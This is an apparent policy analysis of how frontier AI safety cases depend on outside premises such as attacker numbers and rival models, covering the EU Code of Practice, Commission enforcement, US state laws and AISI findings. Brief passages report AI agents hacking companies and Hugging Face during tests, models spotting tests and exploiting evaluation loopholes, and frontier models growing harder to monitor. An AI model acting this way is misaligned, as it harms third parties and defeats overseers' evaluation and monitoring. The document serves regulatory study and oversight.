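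Two requirements partly remedy this. Signatories must look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, where they may well come across news about attackers. Measure 3.5 also gives independent evaluators free access to a company's most capable models, including versions with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already assessed as safe. If an evaluator discovers a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a useful check on premises about test methods, but access to a model does not let evaluators count the people who want to misuse it.

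### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Point 2 also requires the company to set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". This list of conditions is in effect an assumption register, and the AI Office receives it without redactions, except any that national security law requires. In the invented case, one entry could be "more than 300 attempts a year".

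Such a list gives a regulator specific conditions to check. An official could ask the company for its latest estimate of attempts, with its date and supporting evidence, and could notice if a rival had listed a condition that the company had left out. However, like OpenAI's framework, the Code does not require an owner, a sign to watch or a review date for each condition. A company also does not have to list conditions that it could not reasonably have foreseen, and surprises are common among external premises.

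The justification must also include a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin accounts for possible changes in the sources of systemic risk. According to an appendix to the chapter, these sources include the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect. Together, these provisions mean that a company should leave room for the number of attackers to grow. The margin gives everyone more time to notice an increase, but does not require anyone to look for one.

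Measure 7.5, "Material changes to the systemic risk landscape", covers changes that the model itself causes, rather than outside changes. A company must tell the AI Office if developing, selling or using its model materially alters the risk landscape. Examples include a new training technique that makes it easier to train a model on computers in many places, or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

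This information could nevertheless help a regulator monitor the external premises of other companies' safety cases. Suppose one developer reports a training technique that greatly reduces the cost of building a capable model, and a second developer's safety case assumes that no comparable model will be freely available for two years. The AI Office would know about both the technique and the assumption it bears on. It could ask the second developer to reassess the assumption, but would have to avoid revealing the first developer's trade secrets.

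### When a company must update the report

Measure 7.6 contains two separate rules. The general one is that signatories must update a Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. a condition listed under Measure 7.2 has come about;
2. the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially;
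3. its uses, or the systems that contain it, have changed or will change materially;
4. a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
5. other developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because they undermine the tests behind it or greatly improve testing methods.

The general rule covers external premises. A rise to 320 attempts would meet a listed condition, and a near miss with a rival's similar model would also count. An unlisted change, such as the failure of a defence that everyone had assumed would hold, would come under the last example. The examples of grounds in OpenAI's own framework, described in the previous section, are narrower and do not mention a listed condition coming true or the discovery that an assessment is inaccurate.

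Under the other rule, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. The Code waives this requirement if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similar to or safer than one already assessed as safe.

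The waiver for unchanged models makes sense as a way to avoid repeating laboratory tests, but much less sense for external premises, which can fail while the model stays the same. A rise in attackers does not change a model's "affordances" in the ordinary meaning of the term, because the examples in Measure 7.6 are further training, additional tools and more computing power. A lawyer might argue otherwise, because the appendix lists affordances and other sources of risk under one heading.

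The waiver may not matter much for a company's newest hosted model, since developers often change such models and replace them within months. It matters more for a model that stays in use unchanged. The six-month rule does not cover an older model that is no longer among the company's most capable. Even a new report does not fully solve the problem, because signatories need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A company could test a new model thoroughly but reuse an old estimate of the number of attackers because it wrongly decided that the estimate was still sound.

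If the six-month rule does not apply, a purely external change can trigger an update only through the "reasonable grounds" rule. One objection is that a company that never looks for such changes will never have grounds to update. The AI Office could reply that such a company is breaking Measure 3.5, whose purpose is to find out whether an update is necessary, and that signatories must interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That reply is persuasive, but it would be simpler to require companies to check their listed conditions every six months and send the AI Office the results, even if the model had not changed. The Code's drafters asked the Commission to provide for regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, and a review could add this duty.

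### One outside change, step by step

Suppose attempts in the invented case rise to a rate of 320 a year. The assistant now adds 0.16 successes a year, slightly above the limit. The model has not changed, nobody has suffered serious harm, and the company had listed "more than 300 attempts a year" in its Model Report. The company reviews its estimates every three months, although the Code does not require it to. The dates in the table are invented, except for the last interval.

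| Day | What happens | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attempts reach a yearly rate of 320 | Events outside the company |
| 90 | The company's quarterly review finds the rise | The company's own schedule |
| 150 | The company finishes its reassessment and approves a new report | "A reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware |
| 157 | The AI Office receives the report | Measure 7.7: five business days after approval |

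Only the last week comes from a numerical deadline. The other 150 days depend on how often the company looks and how long it takes to reassess the risk. Measure 7.7 also allows up to 15 more business days for the report if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. That extension is meant to help a company place a model on the market, so it should seldom apply to an update like this one.

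The company can reduce the risk before day 157. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue with a model only if the risks are acceptable, and it must act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. To get back to 0.15 added successes at 320 attempts, it would have to lower the average gain in the chance of success from 0.05 to about 0.047 percentage points. Stronger filters might achieve that. If not, the company could restrict access or withdraw the model.

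Without the quarterly review, the six-month update would have been a natural time to discover the rise, but the waiver applies. The company must still assess its overall safety framework at least every 12 months, and it might notice then. Otherwise, whether it finds out depends on a serious incident, the release of another model or a tip from outside. The Code is far stricter once harm has occurred. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code sets no comparable deadline for a failed premise that has not yet led to harm.

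### The scientific panel and the Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, regulators can learn of a risk even if the developer has not noticed it. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

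Experts in biology or cybersecurity may well learn of a change before a company does, and they have no product to protect. However, an alert has to concern a risk from a model, so a report that attempts have doubled worldwide would not be enough on its own. The panel would need to explain which models the change makes dangerous, which would require knowing what their safety cases assume. It can ask the Commission to request this information from a provider. The Commission also does not have to act on an alert.

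The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Some of its powers, summarised in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), are better suited than others to monitoring external premises.

A request for information under Article 91 is probably the most useful option. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must specify what information the Commission wants and why, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office could ask every provider for its current estimate of attempts and the date it last checked. This would give companies' irregular reviews a deadline and let the office compare the answers.

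The Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. An evaluation might show that a new prompting method makes an old model more dangerous, but the Commission would have to combine that result with evidence from elsewhere on how many people are trying to misuse the model.

The Commission can then use Article 93 to require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The requirement for an evaluation could slow the Commission down when only the number of attackers has changed, because it would have to test a model that behaves exactly as before. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines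 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, which should make neglecting a reassessment more expensive than carrying it out.

### How the Commission had used its powers by late 2026

The first test came from the models, not from a change in attackers or defences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both developers had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

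In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead reports that the 30 or more companies were asked about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific, and if it is correct, the safety requests may have reached only a few firms.

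Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office sent requests on safety, outside evaluation and monitoring on the experts' advice. The article mentions advice but not a qualified alert, so it is little evidence of how well the alert procedure works.

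The incidents also raised a legal question, because they happened during tests and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. Companies may challenge that interpretation. The dispute matters less for most external premises, since a rise in outside attackers, for example, mainly affects models the public can already use.

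On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response.

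Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of the reported questions, this one comes closest to checking an external premise. If the reports are right, several safety cases may rest on monitoring methods that no longer work as well as the developers assumed. A regulator that puts the same question to two developers can find out whether the problem affects one model or the whole field. The other reported questions concern what the companies' models did and how the companies responded, not up-to-date estimates of attackers or defences.

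By late November 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, a market restriction or an evaluation of its own in response to these incidents. Virkkunen told ECO in November that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, though some headlines called the October requests an investigation. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. The signatories also argued that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

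Four months is too short to judge the system. So far, the AI Office has shown that it can question several companies, compare their answers and ask again, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can detect a failed external premise before an incident draws attention to it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

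California's SB 53 regulates individual models more loosely than the EU does. A developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to reassess an unchanged public model when attackers become more capable or a defence fails.

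A company could write such a duty into its framework, and the state could then enforce it, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the company decides what to promise, and Stelling and colleagues found in late 2025 that few companies had promised to monitor outside risk levels. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the EU's.

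SB 53 does take some account of the outside world. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model provides if the same information is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so whether a danger counts can depend on what others have published. The law also directs California's Department of Technology to review technological developments every year and recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model". A public body therefore monitors outside developments, but it does so to keep the law up to date, and its findings need not lead a company to revisit its safety case.

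New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a yearly review of each company's safety protocol, to account for changes in its models' capabilities and in industry best practices. Changes in best practices happen outside the company, but the text did not mention other outside changes, such as those in attackers, defences or rival models. Amendments agreed with the governor have since brought the law much closer to California's, with a published framework and a yearly review.

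Neither state has an equivalent of Measure 7.2's list of conditions that would invalidate a model's safety justification. A company that operates in both the EU and the United States may still adopt one set of procedures for all its models. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a section on updating Model Reports. It draws primarily on the EU Code's safety chapter and secondarily on sources that include SB 53. If companies publish such frameworks in California, state officials could enforce the update promises in them, even though SB 53 does not require companies to make those promises.

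## The case for a shared public baseline

Developers and regulators need many of the same facts about the outside world, and neither has to gather all of them alone. A public body could estimate how many people attempt a certain kind of attack, how well hospitals protect their networks, or how quickly freely available models catch up with the best ones. It could then publish the estimates for anyone to use in a safety case.

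The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such observation on 2 December 2026. Developers often use one language model to review another's actions and block harmful ones. During AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make this oversight possible. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Any safety case that relies on this oversight depends on these properties, so one team's measurements could lead several companies to recheck the same premise.

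### One estimate for many safety cases

Pooling the work saves money and can produce a better answer. Suppose five developers each ask ten experts how many people a year attempt the attack in the invented case. Each developer gets an average of 200 with a standard error of 45, so the 95% range is about 110 to 290. A single survey of all fifty experts would shrink the standard error by a factor of √5, to about 20, and narrow the range to roughly 160 to 240.

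If a repeat survey a year later puts the number of attempts at 260, up from 200, a developer working alone cannot tell whether attempts have risen, because the error on the difference between its two surveys is about 64. With pooled surveys the error is about 28, so a rise of 60 is a fairly clear warning. These figures assume that the experts make independent errors, which is doubtful because people who study a rare kind of attack read one another's work. There may also be so few experts that five companies running separate surveys would pay the same ten people for the same opinion.

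Separate estimates may also fail to add up. Suppose 200 people a year attempt the attack, and five developers each assume that 20 of them will use its assistant. Each figure looks plausible, but together they account for only 100 people. If the other 100 use the same five assistants, the average developer faces twice as many attempts as its safety case allows for, and it could not discover this from its own case. A published total would let anyone check whether the developers' estimates add up to it.

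The companies also measure added risk against different baselines, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. A published account of what people could do without the newest models would give both a common starting point. Either could still argue for a different baseline, but it would have to explain why.

Small developers would gain the most. A company with a few dozen staff cannot hire analysts to follow criminal groups, test every rival model and interview hospital security managers. But it could take a published estimate, adjust it for its own product and spend its money on testing its safeguards. Regulators have a similar problem. The Code's drafters warned about this at the AI Office, and many countries have far fewer specialists than the EU. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) highlights the finding that most of the world lacks the technical expertise to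 inspect the AI tools it depends on.

A public body could also help with premises about defenders, where developers have no special insight and the Code of Practice offers little guidance. Hospitals and power companies may be more willing to describe their weaknesses to a government agency than to an AI company that wants to sell them something. AISI already has some of the right contacts. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI working closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies to monitor developments and build resilience.

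One objection is that an error in a shared estimate would spread to every safety case that used it. Publishing the estimate makes errors easier to find if the public body also explains how it reached the estimate. Sometimes it cannot, because a detailed account of how attackers succeed would help attackers. AISI withholds details of its most dangerous tests for this reason. A developer may therefore have to accept some public figures on trust, much like a company that receives a classified warning from its regulator.

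### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an international baseline. World leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, asked for an evidence base to inform important decisions about general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned the report, according to the report's Office of the Chair. AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

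Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 100 experts are involved, including a writing team of more than 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one panel member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The nations include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

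The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also review drafts. Having this many reviewers can catch mistakes, but it may also soften findings.

The writers do not make specific policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for countries with very different policies to support the same report. This also means that they will not tell a developer to reopen a safety case, but they could still publish the fact that makes reopening necessary. For example, they could report that freely available models now trail the best ones by five months. A developer that had assumed a one-year gap would then know to reopen its safety case.

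The second edition is better suited to safety cases than the first. It narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as copyright and environmental impacts. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), technical safeguards and the resilience of society. Together, these sections cover all four kinds of external premise. The edition also uses research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

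However, the report synthesizes existing research, so it cannot supply a figure that nobody has measured. For example, Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of criminal use of AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe such use is. A developer that needed the number of attempts per year could not get it from the report.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. In between, the team published two shorter Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why the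 updates were needed. When the first edition appeared, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them every day.

The same reasoning would justify updates in 2026, but as of early December no Key Update seems to have followed the second edition. A safety case that relied on the report at that point would be using a text that was ten months old.

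### Two other public sources

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is based on the institute's own tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its factsheet, the UK government calls the report a "shared evidence base" for government, industry and researchers, which is very close to a shared public baseline.

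The United Nations has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from every region, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including AI science, agriculture, the economy and child safety.

| | International AI Safety Report | Frontier AI Trends Report | UN panel's Preliminary Report |
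|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Two editions about a year apart, with two updates between them | One edition so far as is known; AISI plans "regular editions" | One report so far; annual reports and shorter thematic briefs to follow |
| Sponsor | The UK government, with support from other countries | The UK government | The United Nations |
| Access to models | Relies on existing research | AISI tests models directly, some before release | Relies on consultations and the scientific community |
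| Form of findings | Written synthesis with some figures | Measured trends, many with error bars, that do not name the models | Broad written assessment with some figures |

AISI's direct access lets its researchers give the same test to several companies' models, including some that rivals cannot yet see. They usually repeat each task ten times per model and report the standard error, so readers can judge whether a small change is likely to be noise. They also warn that they may underestimate what models can do, because they often cannot retrain a model for a task and do not always give it as much computing power as it could use. A developer that wants a conservative estimate of a rival's capabilities should therefore treat AISI's result as a minimum.

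Companies provide that access voluntarily, and events in 2026 showed that it can quickly come into doubt. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The next month, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If AISI lost access to one leading company for six months, its trend lines could miss the most capable models even if its methods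 stayed the same.

Funding is another weak point. AISI is part of a UK government department and also helps to run the *International AI Safety Report*, so a UK budget cut could damage two of the three publications. The UN panel would be less exposed to one government's decision, but its scope is so broad that only part of its work bears on safety cases, and its next annual report is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's own judgement that institutions for independent assessment of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

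A newer plan could produce something closer to a running record. On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, backed a call for independent evaluations of AI models. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The announcement included no timetable or penalties. Still, a directory of dated results from many models would be more convenient for a developer than a report it has to search once a year.

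### How EU rules could use a baseline

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has two provisions that could connect public estimates to companies' duties. One of them, Measure 2.1, requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel of independent experts, and other bodies the office has endorsed for this purpose when they identify the systemic risks a model could pose.

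An endorsement could therefore give a public report some legal weight. A signatory could already find the *International AI Safety Report* through the literature reviews that Measure 3.1 suggests, but it decides how widely to search. If the AI Office endorsed the report for Measure 2.1, the signatory would have to consider it.

That would not make the report's figures binding. Measure 2.1 concerns which risks a company examines, so a company could consider an official estimate of attackers and then use a lower one. The measure is also part of the full risk assessment, and it does not trigger a new assessment as soon as a public body publishes bad news.

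The stronger effect might come through Measure 7.6, since published bad news could give a company "reasonable grounds" to update its report even if it had not looked for outside changes. Suppose an endorsed body announced that attempts had risen from 200 to 320 a year, and a company's Model Report listed "more than 300 attempts a year" as a condition that would invalidate its safety case. The company could dispute the estimate, but it could hardly claim it had no reason to look again. The AI Office could send every signatory the same announcement and ask which of their models it affected.

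Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires a signatory that divides a risk into tiers by model capability to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The signatory may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take into account aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other providers.

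This is the closest the Code comes to a baseline that companies build together. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code, discussed it on 27 March 2026. Joint forecasts could help with premises about other models. If five developers expect to reach a dangerous level of capability within the same six months, none of them should assume it will be the only one at that level for two years.

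Developers may not want to tell rivals when their next model will be ready. A public body could collect the forecasts in confidence and publish only the combined range, although with so few leading companies even that might reveal something about one company's plans. The provision is also optional and does not cover attackers or defenders. The Taskforce has since turned to evidence from outside the laboratory. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information on models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and risk assessment.

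### Can the findings serve as triggers?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A trigger eases this dilemma because a developer decides in advance how much evidence is enough. But the trigger has to refer to evidence that somebody publishes in a usable form.

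A finding needs a quantity, so that readers can tell whether it has changed, and a date, so that they know which period it describes. It also needs an uncertainty range, because a developer should respond differently to "250, give or take 10" and "250, give or take 150". Someone must then compare the finding with a threshold, which the developer normally has to supply because only the developer knows at what value its argument fails.

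Two findings listed as key developments in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* show how far this is from current practice. The table summarises them, with a finding from AISI in the last row for comparison. The thresholds are invented.

| Finding | Quantity | Date | Uncertainty range | Threshold a developer could set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks of a certain length | About 30 minutes of a human programmer's time | "Now", in a report of February 2026 | None | 60 minutes |
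| Companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons | None | 2025 | None | The same result for any comparable model |
| Open models trail closed ones by a certain time | 4 to 8 months | 2025 | Two estimates from different measures | Less than 6 months |

The coding finding comes close, because it gives a number and compares it with the figure a year earlier, which was under 10 minutes. The difficulty is the word "reliably". In their article on the October update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited a study in which the best systems could complete tasks of more than two hours by August 2025, but with 50% reliability. AISI found that by mid-2025 models completed software tasks of at least an hour more than 40% of the time.

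These results can all be true because they are based on different tasks and success rates. But a developer that wrote "reassess when agents can do one-hour tasks" in its assumption register could conclude from one source that the trigger had been met and from another that it had not. It would need to specify the test and success rate as well as the task length. The date of a result also matters, because the figure at least tripled in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, 30 minutes in February would have become about 75 minutes by December.

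The biological finding is not quantified, since "meaningfully" could describe a slight improvement in a novice's chances or a very large one. It could still serve as a yes-or-no trigger. Suppose a safety case assumes that no model on the market could give a novice serious help. The developer could promise to reassess the case as soon as any company fails to rule out such help from its own model. This would have happened several times in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they could not rule it out.

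However, the finding is weak evidence of the danger itself, because the companies ran the tests and decided what counted as ruling the danger out. A public report that repeats their conclusions spreads the information more widely but does not check it. If a developer then cited the report in its safety case, the argument could appear to rest on an independent source when it actually rested on competitors' caution.

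AISI's findings are usually easier to use. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That is too imprecise for a developer to check a safety case that assumes a six-month lead. AISI's estimate, published the following month, was four to eight months. The lower figure comes from an index of general benchmarks and the upper from tests of how long a task models can complete, so the true figure for a particular danger could lie outside the range, but the estimate still gives the developer reason to doubt its six-month assumption. AISI has since put the gap for cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A trigger set at "lower end below six months" would have caught that change.

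Even a precise result can omit figures that a safety case needs. AISI compared a group that had only the internet with people without a scientific background who used frontier models. The odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times as high with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But the formula in the misuse safety case uses the difference between two probabilities, which cannot be calculated from an odds ratio alone. If 10% of people succeed without AI, this ratio implies that about 34% succeed with it, a gain of 24 percentage points. If only 1% succeed without it, the gain is about 3.5 points. A developer would need each group's success rate, and would then have to judge how much a good written plan improves the chance of completing an attack.

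A short table of estimates in these publications could fix much of this at little cost, giving the test, the date, the range and the next review date for each estimate. It would not require any policy recommendations. The table would be most complete for premises about other models and test methods, because AISI can measure those in a laboratory, and least complete for the number of people who attempt an attack and the time they are willing to spend on it. Model tests cannot supply those last two figures, so a public body would have to pay for the pooled expert survey itself and repeat it often enough to notice a rise from 200 to 260.

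## Who learns first that a premise has failed

Developers, regulators and public institutes can each claim to be best placed to observe the world outside the model. Each could be right about some external premises, because those premises concern very different things.

The developer is best placed to judge whether a change matters to its safety case, because it has the underlying argument. The disagreement is mostly about who notices the change first.

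### What each party can see

| Kind of premise | Who probably sees a change first | What the others cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The developer, if they use its hosted model; otherwise victims and police | Outsiders cannot see the developer's logs, and the developer cannot see attackers who use something else |
| Defenders | The organisations that run the defences, or the national cyber agency that helps them | Developers and AI institutes hear little beyond what these organisations publish |
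| Other available models | The company training the model, then any institute that tests it before release | Rivals cannot test the model until its release |
| Scientific knowledge and test methods | The researchers who make the discovery, often at a developer or an institute | Everyone else has to wait until the researchers share it |

Much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from developers. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, cites reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published between May and July. The reports describe criminals using AI to develop malicious software, steal credentials and run scams. Most of the documented activity involved closed models, but criminals could be using open-weight models just as often, since a company can monitor use only of the models it hosts.

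*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or trace misuse to a source. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so this is partly a developer's account of what it cannot observe. The framework recommends more cautious capability triggers before an open release, because the developer will have so little control afterwards.

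Government agencies see more of the victims. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Of these, 337 required the centre's support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures cover attacks that somebody noticed and reported, but the formula in the misuse safety case requires the number of attempts, including failed ones that nobody noticed. A victim may also not know which AI model the attacker used, if any, so the agency could see attacks double without being able to tell a developer how many involved its model.

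Nobody is well placed to give early warning of attackers who use open-weight models, and the first sign of them may be a successful attack. A safety case that depends on how many of these attackers there are needs a wide margin for error, whoever monitors that premise.

The NCSC is much better placed to learn about defenders' weaknesses. Through its Early Warning service, it notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the same year, so it sometimes knows about a weakness before the organisation does. ITPro also reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing. A developer could use figures like these to check whether its assumptions about defences are realistic, but it would learn of a sudden deterioration months late if it relied on an annual report.

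The company training a model has the first chance to learn what it can do, and an institute with early access comes next. A model can change without an obvious release. AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer version in spring 2026, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A rival that relied on the published results for the earlier version would have underestimated the new one.

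A single developer may also be the first to learn that a premise about test methods has failed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities. If a developer discovers this behaviour in its own model, the finding could cast doubt on every other company's test results, but the others will find out only if the developer tells them.

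### A doubling time that kept falling

AISI's work on cyber capabilities is a good example of an institute tracking an external premise over time. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the longest task the model can complete on its own at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

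The institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles. In November 2025 its estimate was eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

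The method has several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tests were too easy to measure how far ahead these models were. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The limit allows comparisons between models over time but understates what they can do. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

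Still, the February estimate does not depend on any single model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with help from ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates use similar methods and could share a flaw, but all are well below eight months.

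AISI published a newer result on 1 December 2026, from a much harder test that took five months to build. The test simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass. GPT-6.2 Astra passed on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, passed every time it finished a run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

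Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats to the result. The models' safeguards were off, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also much smaller and simpler than most real ones. But a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The test does not produce a new doubling time, so 4.7 months remains AISI's latest published estimate, though its own later results suggest the true doubling time is probably shorter.

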